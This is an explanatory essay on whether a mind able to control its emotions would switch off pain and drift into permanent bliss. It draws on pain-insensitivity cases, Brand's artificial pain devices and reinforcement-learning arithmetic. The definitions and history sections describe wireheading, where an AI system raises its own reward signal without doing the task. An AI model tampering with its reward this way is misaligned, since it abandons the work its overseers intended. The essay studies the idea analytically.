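# Would a mind that could control its own emotions switch off pain, and could it avoid settling into permanent bliss?

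## The question and the argument behind it

People have only indirect control over how they feel. They can take a painkiller or wait for a bad mood to pass, but they cannot decide to stop hurting. Philosophers and writers on future technology have imagined a mind that can set its own feelings as easily as people lift a hand, and have asked what it would do with that ability, especially about pain. Some expect the end of suffering, while others fear that the mind would move, through choices that each looked reasonable, into a state of constant pleasure that it would never want to leave.

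Suppose a carpenter can call up a dial for each of her feelings before her eyes and set it anywhere from 1 to 100 by an act of will. She has just hit her thumb with a hammer, and her pain dial stands at 85. She has looked at the thumb and knows it needs ice and a day's rest, so she learns nothing more from the pain, and she can turn the dial to 1.

*Sliders*, a piece of fiction by the philosopher Pete Mandik in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, describes future humans with a brain implant that has controls of this kind. One user raises their mood from 40 to 60 on a scale from sad to happy, enough to feel cheerful without seeming ecstatic in public. Another sets courage to 70 before asking the boss for a raise, then worries that this is too much swagger and lowers it to 67. The story is invented, including the "human trials" its narrator reports, so it helps readers picture the ability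 but isn't evidence about it.

The carpenter has to decide now whether to turn off the pain in her thumb. A second question is where a long series of such choices would lead, since she will hit her thumb again, lose customers and have dull afternoons, and the dials will be there each time. One withdrawal from a savings account may be sensible even if a habit of withdrawals would empty it. Similarly, an argument that settles what she should do about her thumb doesn't settle what will become of her in thirty years, and a bad outcome in thirty years wouldn't show that today's choice is a mistake.

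### The basic terms

*Hedonic tone* is how good or bad a mental state feels, from agony through neutral to bliss. Psychologists usually call it valence. The carpenter's hedonic tone dropped when the hammer hit her thumb and will rise again as the ice numbs it. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness, distinguishes valence from arousal, which is the intensity of an experience. A quiet evening by the fire can feel as good as a wild dance at a wedding, with much less arousal, so a life of constant pleasure need not be constantly exciting.

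*Emotional control* is the ability to set one's own feelings directly, without changing the circumstances that caused them. Turning the dial counts as emotional control, but putting ice on the thumb doesn't, because the ice acts on the injury. A painkiller falls somewhere between the two, because it leaves the injury alone but works slowly and coarsely, and on few feelings. In *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) called for technology to eliminate pain, or at least to place it under conscious control, so that he would have it "only when and if I want it."

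*Self-modification* is a broader term for any change that an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) makes to its own feelings, desires, values or decision process. The carpenter modifies a feeling when she turns down her pain, and she would modify a desire if she deleted her wish to deliver orders on time. Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counts changes to the motivational system among the ways a digital mind could improve itself, alongside better algorithms and new mental modules. By a digital mind he means an artificial intelligence or an upload, a human mind running on a computer. Feelings and desires are hard to separate in practice, because someone who no longer feels bad about late orders may soon stop caring whether they are late.

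*Wireheading* means producing pleasure or reward directly instead of through the achievements it normally signals. The carpenter wireheads if she gives herself the satisfaction of having finished a table before she has cut any wood. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* describes an agent with a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is. In wireheading, something raises the counter although the agent has met none of its goals. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* points out that reward signals in animals consist of electrical impulses and chemical molecules, which electrodes or drugs can imitate.

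Turning pain down to neutral is not wireheading in this strict sense, because it produces no reward. But it is similar in that the agent changes what it feels without fixing the injury that caused the feeling. Much of the dispute is about how far turning off pain takes an agent toward wireheading.

*Value drift* is a gradual change in what an agent values that its earlier self would not have approved as a whole. Suppose the carpenter reduces her irritation with fussy customers and, a year later, the small shame she feels at a badly cut joint. She has a reason each time. After ten years and many such adjustments, she no longer cares whether her furniture is any good. She would have refused that change if someone had offered it to her all at once.

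*Blissful stasis* is a lasting state of high pleasure that the agent has no motive to leave. The carpenter sits in her workshop with every pleasant feeling at 100, someone else brings her meals, and she has no motive to get up. A person could be extraordinarily happy without being in stasis. A commenter in *Why no wireheading*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines a change in brain chemistry that gives a person a very high happiness set point, the level around which mood normally settles. The person keeps roughly the present range of emotion, and their mood still dips when something unpleasant happens. Those dips would still give that person motives to act.

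### Where the idea comes from

The word wireheading comes from science fiction that drew on laboratory work. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their brains electrically. Larry Niven imagined humans doing the same with a pleasure implant in "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) and related stories, where users usually die because they neglect food and other basic needs. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, saw an opportunity in the same science. In his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce called for abolishing suffering in all sentient life through drugs, genetic engineering and other technologies. He wants minds to stay responsive to the world rather than remain in unchanging bliss. AI researchers later adopted Niven's word for a system that alters its own reward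 signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

Most of this history concerns a sudden leap into pleasure. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* and R. Scott Bakker's story "Crash Space" explore a slower route through small adjustments. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel saw the potential for a vicious cycle in Bakker's story.

### Pleasure as a goal and pleasure as a signal

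Whether the carpenter loses anything by turning her dials depends on what pleasure is for. In *Controlling Pleasure*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies (2008) uses the example of raking a lawn to describe how pleasure usually works. A person rakes, then perceives that the lawn is done. The perception causes a reaction in the brain that gives pleasure, and the pleasure makes similar behaviour more likely in future. Perception and pleasure both take place inside the head, so a person could, in principle, have the pleasure without the raking.

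In this chain, pleasure signals that the person has met a goal, here a tidy lawn. So producing the pleasure directly is like pushing the needle of a fuel gauge to "full" with a finger.

But people also pursue some pleasures for their own sake. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives the taste of good food as an example and concedes that there is no real justification for refusing wireheading in such cases, because "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure." The same commenter traces the general intuition against wireheading to a shift from instrumental values (things wanted as a means) to terminal ones (things wanted for themselves). A carpenter may have taken up the trade because finishing a table felt good, and later come to want good tables for themselves. The feeling alone would then no longer give her everything she wants. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* explains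 that Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the same name rests on a related idea, that people value doing things and not just the experience of doing them.

How bad blissful stasis is depends on this distinction. A philosophical hedonist holds that hedonic tone is the only thing good or bad in itself, so to a hedonist secure and endless bliss is not a failure, except perhaps towards others whom the blissful agent might have helped. Anyone who also wants tables, friendships or knowledge will count it as a loss, however good it feels. The distinction applies to pain too, which both signals damage and is bad to have. The carpenter would like to keep the signal without the badness.

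Davies also imagines a button on the chest that gives an enormous surge of pleasure at every press. He expects most people to want it at first and then have second thoughts, since nobody with one would have much reason to work for anything. He would decline it himself because he values being productive and improving the world. Most people with ordinary values seem likely to do the same, so a sudden jump to extreme pleasure is not the main danger. Mandik's fictional engineers do fear such a jump, and picture a user who turns pleasure up to 100 and freezes in ecstasy. But an agent that would refuse the jump might still reach the same state through a series of increases, each too small to be worth refusing.

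### The argument in steps

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala lists constraints that have so far kept human minds recognisably human, one of which is that people cannot rewrite their desires. He grants that permanent bliss is unappealing now, but supposes that someone has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then looks less bad to them, and they edit a little more. He adds that envy of people who are never unhappy would create social pressure to edit, and that the option never goes away. The same reasoning can start from pain.

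1. Pain is bad for the one who has it.
2. The agent can remove it at no visible cost.
3. Each removal makes the next adjustment easier to accept.
4. At the end no feeling remains that would prompt a change.

The conclusion is that an agent that can control its own emotions will start with a sensible decision about a sore thumb and end up in permanent, blissful stasis.

Few people would deny the first premise, although philosophers disagree about what makes it true. According to *Pain's Evils*, most writers think pain is intrinsically bad either because it is unpleasant or because the sufferer dislikes it. The paper defends both answers together, arguing that a pain is a composite that can include fear, helplessness and beliefs about what the pain means, as well as the painful sensation. It adds a second evil, which is that pain necessarily undermines self-control. If that is right, the carpenter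 has a further reason to use the dial, since at 85 she is in a poor state to decide anything. But if a pain is a composite, there may be no single dial for it. The next section considers which of pain's components make it bad and which are useful.

Pain's usefulness is the weak point of premise 2, which depends heavily on the word "visible". Marvin Minsky's *From Pain to Suffering* notes that pain may lead a creature to shake off whatever is hurting it, and may keep it from moving an injured part, which helps the part rest and heal. A carpenter who feels no pain may pick the hammer up again with a cracked bone in her thumb, because no feeling warns her of the harm that will follow. In Mandik's extreme example, a trial subject with willpower near 100 decides on a whim to walk across North America, carries on through blisters and a sprained ankle, and dies at the finish.

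Premise 2 also assumes that the technology works and can adjust each feeling separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave grounds for doubt in a 2009 essay. *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions* summarises his point that a phrase as short as "change sex" stands for an extraordinarily complex cognitive transformation with many hidden subproblems. "Turn off the pain" may be another such phrase. The thought experiment assumes this control is possible anyway. The section on evolved minds discusses why evolution never supplied it, which bears on how large the hidden drawbacks are. A later section uses decision theory to ask whether switching off pain is still rational once the agent has taken those drawbacks into account.

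Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and it is weaker than it looks. Even if each step makes the next one easier, the steps may not continue. The carpenter might make three adjustments, be content, and never think about the dials again. She reaches stasis only if she keeps adjusting them in the same direction. The section on small changes examines when a series would continue like that, and the section on animals, patients and AI systems looks at cases where something like the dial has existed. Two later sections consider whether an agent's attachment to its own free will, or its capacity for regret, might stop the series partway.

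The fourth premise explains why the agent stays in bliss once it is there. Boredom, hunger or loneliness would ordinarily get the carpenter out of her chair, but she has turned them all off. The premise assumes that only a feeling could get her up. Yet people sometimes act on a plan or a promise with no particular feeling behind it. If an agent in bliss can do the same, a note reading "all dials back to 50 on Monday" might be enough. Writers have mostly proposed safeguards meant to set up something like this in advance, while the agent still has a motive to do so.

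It is possible to accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third can advise the carpenter to turn off the pain and not worry about it further. Someone who accepts all four as a description of what happens to an unprotected agent can also advise her to turn off the pain in her thumb, as long as she first sets up something to stop her later.

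## What pain does, and which parts of it could be removed

When the hammer hits the carpenter's thumb, nerve endings respond to the damage and send signals to her spinal cord. She feels a throbbing at the tip of her left thumb. The throbbing is unpleasant, and she wants it to stop. She pulls her hand back and keeps the thumb still for the rest of the day. The next morning, she holds the nails with pliers instead of her fingers.

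This everyday sequence has several parts. *Nociception* is the detection of damage by the nerves, which can happen without any feeling. The sensation carries information about where the damage is and what kind it is. The *unpleasantness of pain* is the part that hurts and drives her to act. Learning and avoidance follow, from the reflex that pulls her hand away to her use of pliers the next morning. These parts normally occur together, but if they can be separated, she could adjust each one and might reduce what makes pain bad while keeping what protects her. The evidence comes mostly from people in whom a gene, a brain injury or a drug has removed one part and left others.

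### People who do not feel their injuries

Some people are born unable to feel pain. Patients with the most extreme forms bite off their fingertips, lips and tongue, and often break bones, according to *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* (Habib, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2017). A major cause is inheriting two faulty copies of *SCN9A*, a gene for a sodium channel in sensory nerves. People with two faulty copies also cannot smell. Their painlessness comes partly from a surplus of the body's own opioids, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, can restore some of the pain.

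The paper's main subject is an Italian family, the Marsilis, in which a grandmother, her two daughters and three grandchildren have a milder condition. A broken arm or leg causes them no pain, or pain for only a few seconds, and they can go on using the limb. They often discover burns by seeing them. But they feel light touch normally, and headaches, lower back pain and childbirth hurt them. The researchers injected capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, into one daughter's forearm. She immediately reported very intense pain, which disappeared abruptly after 50 to 60 seconds.

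All six relatives carry the same one-letter change in *ZFHX2*, a gene that is active in damage-sensing neurons and probably regulates other genes. Relatives share much of their DNA, and these six also share a rare variant of a second gene, which prediction software rated as harmless. The case for *ZFHX2* is stronger because mice with the equivalent mutation were also less sensitive to pain.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, had an operation on her thumb joint at 66 that patients normally find very painful. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards, so she was referred to geneticists, who investigated her case when she was 67. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that all her life she had felt no pain from cuts and burns, nor from a wrist fracture, and that she often smelled her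 own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

She had inherited two genetic variations. One is a common variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a nearby deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters, which removes the start of a related stretch that the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter, who lack the deletion, feel pain normally.

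Cameron also scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and reported frequent memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence. Mice with raised anandamide have shown less anxiety and poorer short-term memory, so the same mutations may have caused all of these traits, although one case isn't enough to establish that. If they did, the mutations that reduced her pain also reduced her fear and somewhat impaired her memory. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern adds that she broke an arm roller-skating as a child and wasn't treated until it had set at a "funny angle", and that as an adult she almost waited too long to have the damage to her hip and hand treated.

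In both families, the mutations weaken the pain signal near its source, so sensation, unpleasantness and avoidance fade together. It is therefore impossible to tell from the resulting injuries which of the three the person needed most. Finding that out requires cases in which the signal still gets through.

### Sensation without distress, and distress without sensation

In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people recognise a painful stimulus as painful but don't mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published the first in 1928, about a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but hardly reacted when pricked, pinched or struck. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a later report on six patients who neither withdrew from painful stimuli nor showed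 distress. They seemed unable to learn protective behaviour, and five did not react to verbal threats either.

Some people with pain asymbolia also ignore threats, which suggests that more than pain has changed. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) sets out two explanations. The philosopher Nikola Grahek held that pain combines sensation and emotion, and that damage to the posterior insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, stops the two from joining, so the patient feels only the sensation. Klein argues instead that these patients have stopped caring about their bodies. He points out that some are indifferent to loud noises and even to oncoming trucks.

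On Grahek's view, people with asymbolia have undergone roughly the change the carpenter is considering, and their failure to protect themselves suggests that she might fail too. But if Klein is right, they have stopped caring about their bodies, whereas she would still care about hers. She might then look after her thumb, just as she looks after her saws, even if pain no longer felt unpleasant.

Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that patients who receive morphine after pain has begun commonly say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Those who receive it beforehand say they feel no pain. Lobotomy patients also reported feeling pain without minding it. Gerrans adds that their automatic reactions to a painful stimulus stayed intact or grew stronger, which suggests that flinching doesn't depend on being troubled by pain.

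Klein and Duval call morphine a tricky case because people on a powerful opiate may not describe their own minds accurately. Animal experiments don't rely on such descriptions. *Modulation of the Negative Affective Dimension of Pain* describes work by LaGraize and colleagues on rats with nerve damage. A low dose of morphine did not change the pressure at which the rats pulled back a paw, but they made less effort to avoid the place where they had been hurt. This behaviour fits a loss of unpleasantness with the sensation preserved, although the rats could not report what they felt.

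The reverse also occurs. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner et al., 1999) describes a 57-year-old man who had a stroke in the region of the brain that maps touch on the body. The researchers heated small spots of his skin with a laser. According to Grahek's account, which Gwern repeats, when the heat was strong enough the man reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in his arm, but he could not say where it was and rejected words such as "burning" and "slight pain". With this condition, the carpenter would suffer without knowing which finger to put on ice.

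One careful case can prove that the sensation and emotion of pain can separate in a person, but not that they separate cleanly or that a single spot in the brain controls either one. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review, associates damage to the anterior cingulate cortex with a loss of pain's emotional side and damage to the insula with asymbolia. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of both regions, and of the amygdala, on both sides of the brain. The patient, whose hands were put in ice-cold water four times, felt pain and expressed it in face, voice and words. Gerrans concludes from a wider range of conditions that sensation and emotion depend on each other rather than coming from two independent modules. Turning down pain's unpleasantness might therefore require adjusting a whole network.

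There are also too few known cases to show how a person with such a dial would fare over a lifetime. People who injure themselves fatally in childhood don't live to see a geneticist at 67, and people whose insensitivity never causes trouble may not see one either. Cameron's doctors suspect that there are others like her. None of these people chose their condition or could reverse it at will, but the carpenter could turn the dial back up if her hands began to scar. She also has decades of habits that ordinary pain taught her.

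### What the carpenter could change

The least selective change would remove every part of pain, from the throbbing to the urge to protect the thumb. Cameron's life comes closest to showing what that would be like. She managed well in many ways, with a family and a cheerful outlook, but she relied on smell and sight to notice that she was on fire. The carpenter would have to inspect her hands every evening, and she still couldn't see a joint wearing away inside. People who lose feeling through leprosy face the same problem, as the next section describes.

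The carpenter could instead remove only the unpleasantness of pain. She would still know that the tip of her left thumb was throbbing and, judging by the lobotomy patients, would probably still snatch her hand away from a hot stove. But she would lose the pressure to act on slower injuries, which need a week of rest rather than a reflex. Gwern doubts that the remaining sensation would serve pain's function at all. He argues that pain's demand on the mind is what makes it pain, and that without it a burn would just feel warm. If he is right, she would need some other reason to attend to a warm feeling in her thumb. She has one, since she wants to work next month, but she would have to weigh it against her wish to finish the table today.

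She could keep every part of pain but limit how intense it gets. If she set a ceiling of 40, a bruise that used to register 45 and a fracture that used to register 90 would both feel like 40, so she could no longer tell from the pain which was more serious. She could avoid this by reducing every pain to two fifths of its former intensity, so that the fracture still felt twice as bad as the bruise. But whether pain makes her stop also depends on how much she wants to continue. Suppose her desire to finish the table has a strength of 30, and the pain of working with the injury used to be 50. Before the change she would have stopped, but afterward the pain would be only 20 and she would keep working on the injury.

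Pain could also work as an alarm that the carpenter can dismiss once she has noticed it. Gwern compares hunger and thirst to a pop-up window, which a person can usually close after thinking about it, and asks why pain doesn't work the same way. The carpenter did this in the opening example when she looked at her thumb, decided on ice and rest, and turned the dial to 1. This edit keeps pain urgent when she knows least about the injury, but it relies entirely on her judgement at that moment. The Marsilis have something close to an alarm that stops by itself. They feel pain from a fracture for only a few seconds, and they walk on broken legs. A better version would come back if the injury got worse or if she picked up the hammer again. She would also have to avoid dismissing it out of impatience, as patients often did with Paul Brand's artificial pain device, which the next section also discusses.

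### Gradients of well-being

David Pearce, whose manifesto for abolishing suffering appeared in the first section, proposes replacing pain with *gradients of well-being*, in which degrees of pleasure carry the information that pain carries now. He reasons on his website, HedWeb, that a signal needs differences in feeling, but that all of those feelings can be pleasant, just as a thermometer works as well between 20 and 30 degrees as between minus 5 and 5. Even if a mind's worst hours were better than the best hours of anyone alive today, some hours would still be better than others, and the mind could use those differences to decide what to do.

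Suppose the carpenter's hedonic tone is normally 90 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Hitting her thumb with the hammer lowers it to 70. Icing the thumb raises it to 75, and picking up the hammer again lowers it to 65. These changes give her the same guidance as before, but she never feels bad. Pearce also distinguishes his proposal from blissful stasis in this way. In the same essay, which Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) reproduces, he predicts that our descendants will navigate by a multi-dimensional compass of their own design rather than be "blissed out" wireheads.

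People differ in their usual mood, and Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* observes that people with very different set points can usually still hold down jobs. Someone who is nearly always cheerful may already be guided largely by differences between more and less pleasure. But such people don't show that we could do without severe pain, because most of them still suffer when they break a leg.

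A dip in pleasure may not warn urgently enough. A person whose pleasure has dropped to 70 still feels wonderful, and she probably wouldn't drop everything to find a doctor. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whom Reducing Suffering quotes, tried to design a robot that learns only from positive feelings, and found a problem with each version. If the robot enjoys nursing an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys avoiding injury, it will look for danger to escape from. If it enjoys being safe, Schubert doubted that it would attend to an accidental injury. He also considered shifting the whole scale upwards so that no feeling is ever negative. The injured robot would then either do too little about its leg or yell for help as before, and if it yelled as before, he concluded, the pain had not gone away.

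Part of the reason animals don't run on dips in pleasure may be biological. A neuron cannot fire less than zero times a second. If one set of neurons signalled good events by firing faster and bad events by firing slower, it would have to fire rapidly all day to leave room for a drop, and the drop could never exceed that resting rate. A separate system for bad events can stay almost silent until something goes wrong, then fire as fast as it can. Reducing Suffering offers this as a speculation about why brains have separate systems for reward and punishment. The limit on firing rates would be a practical obstacle to turning a human brain into one of Pearce's, but it would not apply to a mind that stored its feelings as numbers, where a fall from 1,000 to 100 is as easy to represent as a fall from 0 to minus 900.

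### Adding a constant to every reward

Whether the position of zero matters to behaviour has an exact answer in reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, sets out the argument. An agent lives for a fixed number of steps, n, and receives a reward at each one. It chooses its actions to make the total, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, as large as possible. Now add the same constant c to every reward:

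(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (rₙ + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + n × c

The extra amount, n × c, is the same whatever the agent does, so the course of action that was best before is still the best. If c is large enough, all the negative rewards become positive and the agent behaves as it did before.

Suppose the carpenter loses 2 points a day for three days if she rests her thumb, a total of −6. If she works through the pain, she loses nothing for two days and then 10 points on the third, when the injury flares up, a total of −10. Rest is better by 4 points. If we add 20 points to each day, rest gives 18 + 18 + 18 = 54 and work gives 20 + 20 + 10 = 50. Rest is still better by 4 points, and she has no negative days.

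This is a good reply to the worry about urgency, but only for an agent that keeps looking for the best option. Such an agent compares totals, and the shift doesn't change the differences between them. Reducing Suffering points out that people are closer to satisficers, who stop searching once things are good enough. Suppose the carpenter deals with a problem only when her hedonic tone falls below 50. If an injury after the shift takes her from 90 to 70, she will do nothing about it. Pearce's plan would have to raise her standard of "good enough" along with her hedonic tone, so that 70 prompted the action that 30 prompts today.

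The algebra also requires that the agent cannot affect how long it lives. When different choices lead to lives of different lengths, n differs between options, and adding c favours the longer lives. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An agent on a grid loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task, so it takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to each step's reward, turning −1 into +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal, because every extra step now earns a point.

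*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in programs that learned to imitate demonstrations. Programs given only positive rewards failed the task in every simulated environment and kept going until time ran out. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end a run, but when there were other ways, programs given negative rewards tended to finish sooner and succeed less often.

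Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a starker version of this point for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. In their model, death is equivalent to a reward of zero for ever. If no reward is negative and the agent expects some positive reward, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Adding the same constant to death's zero as to the other rewards would restore the original preferences. A designer can do this for a program, but the carpenter cannot make being dead pleasant.

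A higher baseline can therefore change her choice even if she never felt bad to begin with. Suppose roofing would give her 40 years at 10 points a year, and furniture-making 45 safer years at 8. If she maximises the total, she chooses roofing, by 400 points to 360. If every year is 80 points better, she chooses furniture-making, by 3,960 to 3,600. A being that lived on gradients of bliss and maximised its total would guard its life more closely than people do, and would give up more of the quality of each year in exchange for extra years.

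This arithmetic doesn't show where suffering begins. Tomasik finds it absurd that an agent that behaves identically after the shift should be happy merely because its numbers are no longer negative, especially as a computer stores positive and negative numbers alike as strings of ones and zeros. He considers setting the zero point by whether an agent would rather have an experience than have nothing. That fits the results about death, but he objects that pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die. He finds it more plausible that a bad experience is one the agent tries to get out of and to have less of in future. But a program that balances a pole could equally well be described as seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

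Pearce's proposal therefore has to change more than the numbers on the dial. Reducing Suffering supposes that a state is painful because of what it does in the mind. If so, a dip that seized the carpenter's attention, frightened her and drove out every other thought would be pain, even if her dial read 70. Her dips would have to work differently from pain, perhaps by holding her attention without frightening her, while still getting her to put down the hammer.

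## Why evolved minds cannot switch pain off at will

People already have some influence over how much they hurt, but far less than the carpenter's dial would give them. In *From Pain to Suffering*, Minsky lists tricks such as rubbing the sore place, pinching a different one, or keeping busy with something else. He also quotes Dennett, who observes that people who study a headache closely find "no room left to mind" it. But studying a headache soon gets boring, and then the headache hurts again.

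One hypothesis for why no animal evolved the dial is that pain protects an animal only if the animal cannot easily override it. Information about damage would not be enough. The signal would also have to be unpleasant, and the animal would have to be unable to turn off the unpleasantness whenever it preferred to carry on. If this is right, the alarm that the carpenter can dismiss has a flaw that better engineering won't fix. The best-known evidence comes from a surgeon who tried to create artificial pain.

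### Brand's artificial pain system

Paul Brand treated people with leprosy in India and later in Louisiana, where he tried to give a substitute for pain to patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. Brand (1993) describes this work in *Pain*, a memoir he wrote with the journalist Philip Yancey. His team put small sensors into gloves and socks to measure pressure and heat. When a reading reached a dangerous level, a circuit sent a warning that the patient could still perceive.

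The team first used sounds and flashing lights as warnings, which patients noticed but ignored. A man turning a screwdriver hard enough to damage his hand would hear the alarm, decide it was a false alarm, and keep turning. Gwern, who draws on the book in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and continuing had an immediate benefit.

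Brand's team then tried electric shocks in the armpit, where patients still had feeling. The shocks did make people stop. But one volunteer got a shock while straining at a rusted bolt on a motorcycle he was repairing. He reached under his shirt, disconnected a wire, forced the bolt loose, and reconnected the wire.

Brand eventually gave up. The equipment was expensive, kept breaking down, and captured very little of what a healthy hand feels. The problem he saw no way around, though, was that the patients controlled the equipment. He concluded that pain has to be unpleasant and persist while the danger lasts, and that the patient must not be able to switch it off.

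The volunteer disconnected the wire when he was putting the most force on his hand. Other people with such a switch would probably do the same, because pain interferes most with what they are doing when it is strongest. Someone who turned off her pain for only a minute a day might therefore lose most of its protection.

Brand based his conclusion on what he saw his patients do, not on comparing injury rates with and without the switch. The carpenter may also take her pain more seriously than his patients took a buzzer, because she has trusted it all her life, while they had good reason to distrust a glove that often broke.

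However, people can learn to ignore even a perfectly reliable alarm. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, discuss what Nesse and Schulkin call the smoke detector principle, which is that an occasional false alarm is better than missing a fire. Suppose the carpenter loses 10 points when she stops work and 1,000 when she is seriously injured, and one warning in 50 is about a serious injury. Over 50 warnings, she loses 500 points if she obeys them all and 1,000 if she ignores them all. Yet each time she ignores one, she has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding serious injury, so she will usually conclude from experience that the warnings don't matter, and she may lose the use of her thumb before she learns otherwise.

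### A slow test and a fast learner

Gwern fits Brand's failure into a more general account of learning, which has two levels. The first is a reliable but slow test. In his example, a business owner makes millions of decisions and learns only whether the firm has gone bankrupt, not which decision was the mistake. The second is a faster learner, such as a manager who tracks daily sales. She can correct a mistake within a week, but she may be tracking the wrong thing. The slow test limits how far the fast learner can go wrong, since a firm with excellent sales figures but no profits will eventually close.

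He finds the same structure in a project at the AI company DeepMind, where researchers trained programs to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each program learned quickly during a match from the points it scored. But a program can collect points and still lose, for instance by not cooperating with its team. The researchers therefore kept a population of 30 programs and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of those that won more matches. This second process adjusted the rewards the programs learned from.

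In animals, the slow test is survival and reproduction, and the fast learner is the brain. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so it needs a substitute for the test while it is still alive. Gwern proposes that pain is this substitute. Pain gives constant feedback on the state of skin, muscles and joints, and because it is unpleasant, the animal has to count it against any plan that causes it. People can still decide that a benefit outweighs the pain, as when they get vaccinated or, in an extreme case, saw off a trapped hand. If the benefit they expected never arrives, the pain continues to count against the plan until they change it.

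The alternative would be a mind that enjoyed whatever it had decided to do. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a nervous system of this kind, in which running across hot desert sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do. Gwern asks what would happen if the sand were hotter than expected or the water weren't there. Such a mind couldn't tell from its feelings that it had made the wrong decision.

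This also explains why a switch would be dangerous for the fast learner. Suppose finishing the table today is worth 30 points to the carpenter. She thinks that working on will do 10 points of damage to her thumb, but the true figure is 50. If pain adds a penalty of 40 that she cannot remove, she compares 30 with 50 and stops. If she has the dial, she decides whether to use it based on the same wrong estimate of 10, which the pain would have corrected, so she turns the pain down and keeps working.

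Pain is not very reliable either. Gwern counts chronic pain as useless, and notes that lying too long in one position can cause sores even though it seems harmless. Pain is still a valuable check because its errors are mostly different from the planner's. The carpenter's wish to finish the table biases her estimate, but the nerves in her thumb respond to the damage whatever she wants.

Gwern grants that a superintelligent machine would not need pain that hurts if it planned every movement a thousand times a second, taking all possible damage into account. His argument therefore weakens as a mind's planning improves.

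### Pain as the price of acting

A program may also be unable to keep its reward signal from affecting its plans, but few people conclude that the program is in agony. Kolodny and colleagues begin with this difficulty. Engineers can make a self-driving car avoid danger by giving it a suitable numerical reward, with no apparent need for feelings. Reflexes pull a person's hand off a hot stove, and her brain could in principle record "do not touch the stove" without hurting her. So the researchers look for something feelings do that reflexes and rewards do not.

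Kolodny and colleagues draw their answer from the biology of honest signals. When a parent bird returns with food, all the chicks have a reason to beg. But begging uses energy, so a chick that isn't very hungry gains less from it, which keeps the signal roughly honest. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that competing plans within one brain need a similar deterrent to exaggeration. They explain it using the *actor-critic* design from reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) evaluates the results. Their version has many actors and works as follows.

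1. Several actors compete to control the body, each with its own plan. One of the carpenter's might be for finishing the table and another for resting her thumb.
2. Each actor has a store of confidence, like the balance of a bank account, which reflects how well it has done before.
3. An actor that wants control must first pay a cost out of this store. The cost is the same for every actor, so those with more confidence can afford it more easily.
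4. The critic combines information about damage and other results into a single score, and gives the actors credit or blame.
5. Actors whose confidence was justified get their payment back and more. Overconfident ones run low and lose control.

On this account, pain is the payment of the cost in step 3, and more intense pain is a higher cost. For example, the carpenter's table-finishing actor might have 100 units of confidence and her resting actor 70. If the injury sets the cost at 40, the table-finishing actor pays it and takes control, but the carpenter works badly with a sore thumb, so the actor earns nothing back and is left with 60. The resting actor now has the larger balance, and the carpenter puts the hammer down. If she had turned her dial to 1, each attempt would have cost one unit, and the table-finishing actor could have failed 30 times before its balance fell to 70.

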